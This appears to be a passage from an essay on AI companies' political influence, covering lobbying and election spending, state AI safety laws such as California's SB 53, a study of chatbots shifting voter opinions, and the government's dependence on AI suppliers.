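AI developers have spent modestly on lobbying and much more on elections. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta, which also lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported about $26 million.

Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes separate AI rules in each state, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its large donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

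A political committee's win rate is poor evidence of what its money achieved, because donors often back candidates who were likely to win anyway. Lawmakers may also change their positions to keep a committee from spending against them, and election results would not show that.

AI companies have both won and lost fights over legislation. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, while several industry groups opposed it. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

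Parts of the technology industry supported a proposal to restrict state AI laws for years, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The industry could not prevent every law it disliked, but its opposition probably helped weaken the laws that passed.

AI companies have split over safety rules. Their split resembles the one between British manufacturers and landowners, and it gives lawmakers who want regulation a rich ally, though a company may favor rules that suit its own business. A tax on chips or AI profits would do more than safety rules to limit the wealth gap, but the companies would have a stronger common interest in defeating it.

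### What AI adds to money

There is already experimental evidence that AI can change political opinions. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, voters talked with chatbots that argued for a candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points. These people had agreed to take part, though, and most voters have little reason to spend several minutes with a campaign's chatbot. If persuasion becomes cheap, getting voters' attention may become the main expense, which would favor whoever owns the apps they already use.

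The claim that AI will give the rich an advantage in lobbying still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Sharp and colleagues suggest that well-funded groups could use large numbers of AI agents to overwhelm public consultations. Something similar happened with simpler software in 2017, when American regulators asked for comments on internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, but a single college student had sent 7.7 million on the other side. Automation helped both sides flood the consultation, and the regulators repealed the rules as they had already planned.

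A company can also gain influence if the government can't easily replace it. Most of the evidence for this comes from older industries. For example, the Defense Department helped Bell keep its equipment maker. In June 2025, after Trump threatened Elon Musk's government contracts, Musk said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft NASA relied on to carry crews to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

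A dispute in February 2026 tested the US government's dependence on an AI supplier. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, but gave the department six months to replace them. He could give that order because OpenAI and others sold similar models. If Anthropic had been years ahead of every other supplier, the government would have lost capabilities it couldn't get elsewhere.
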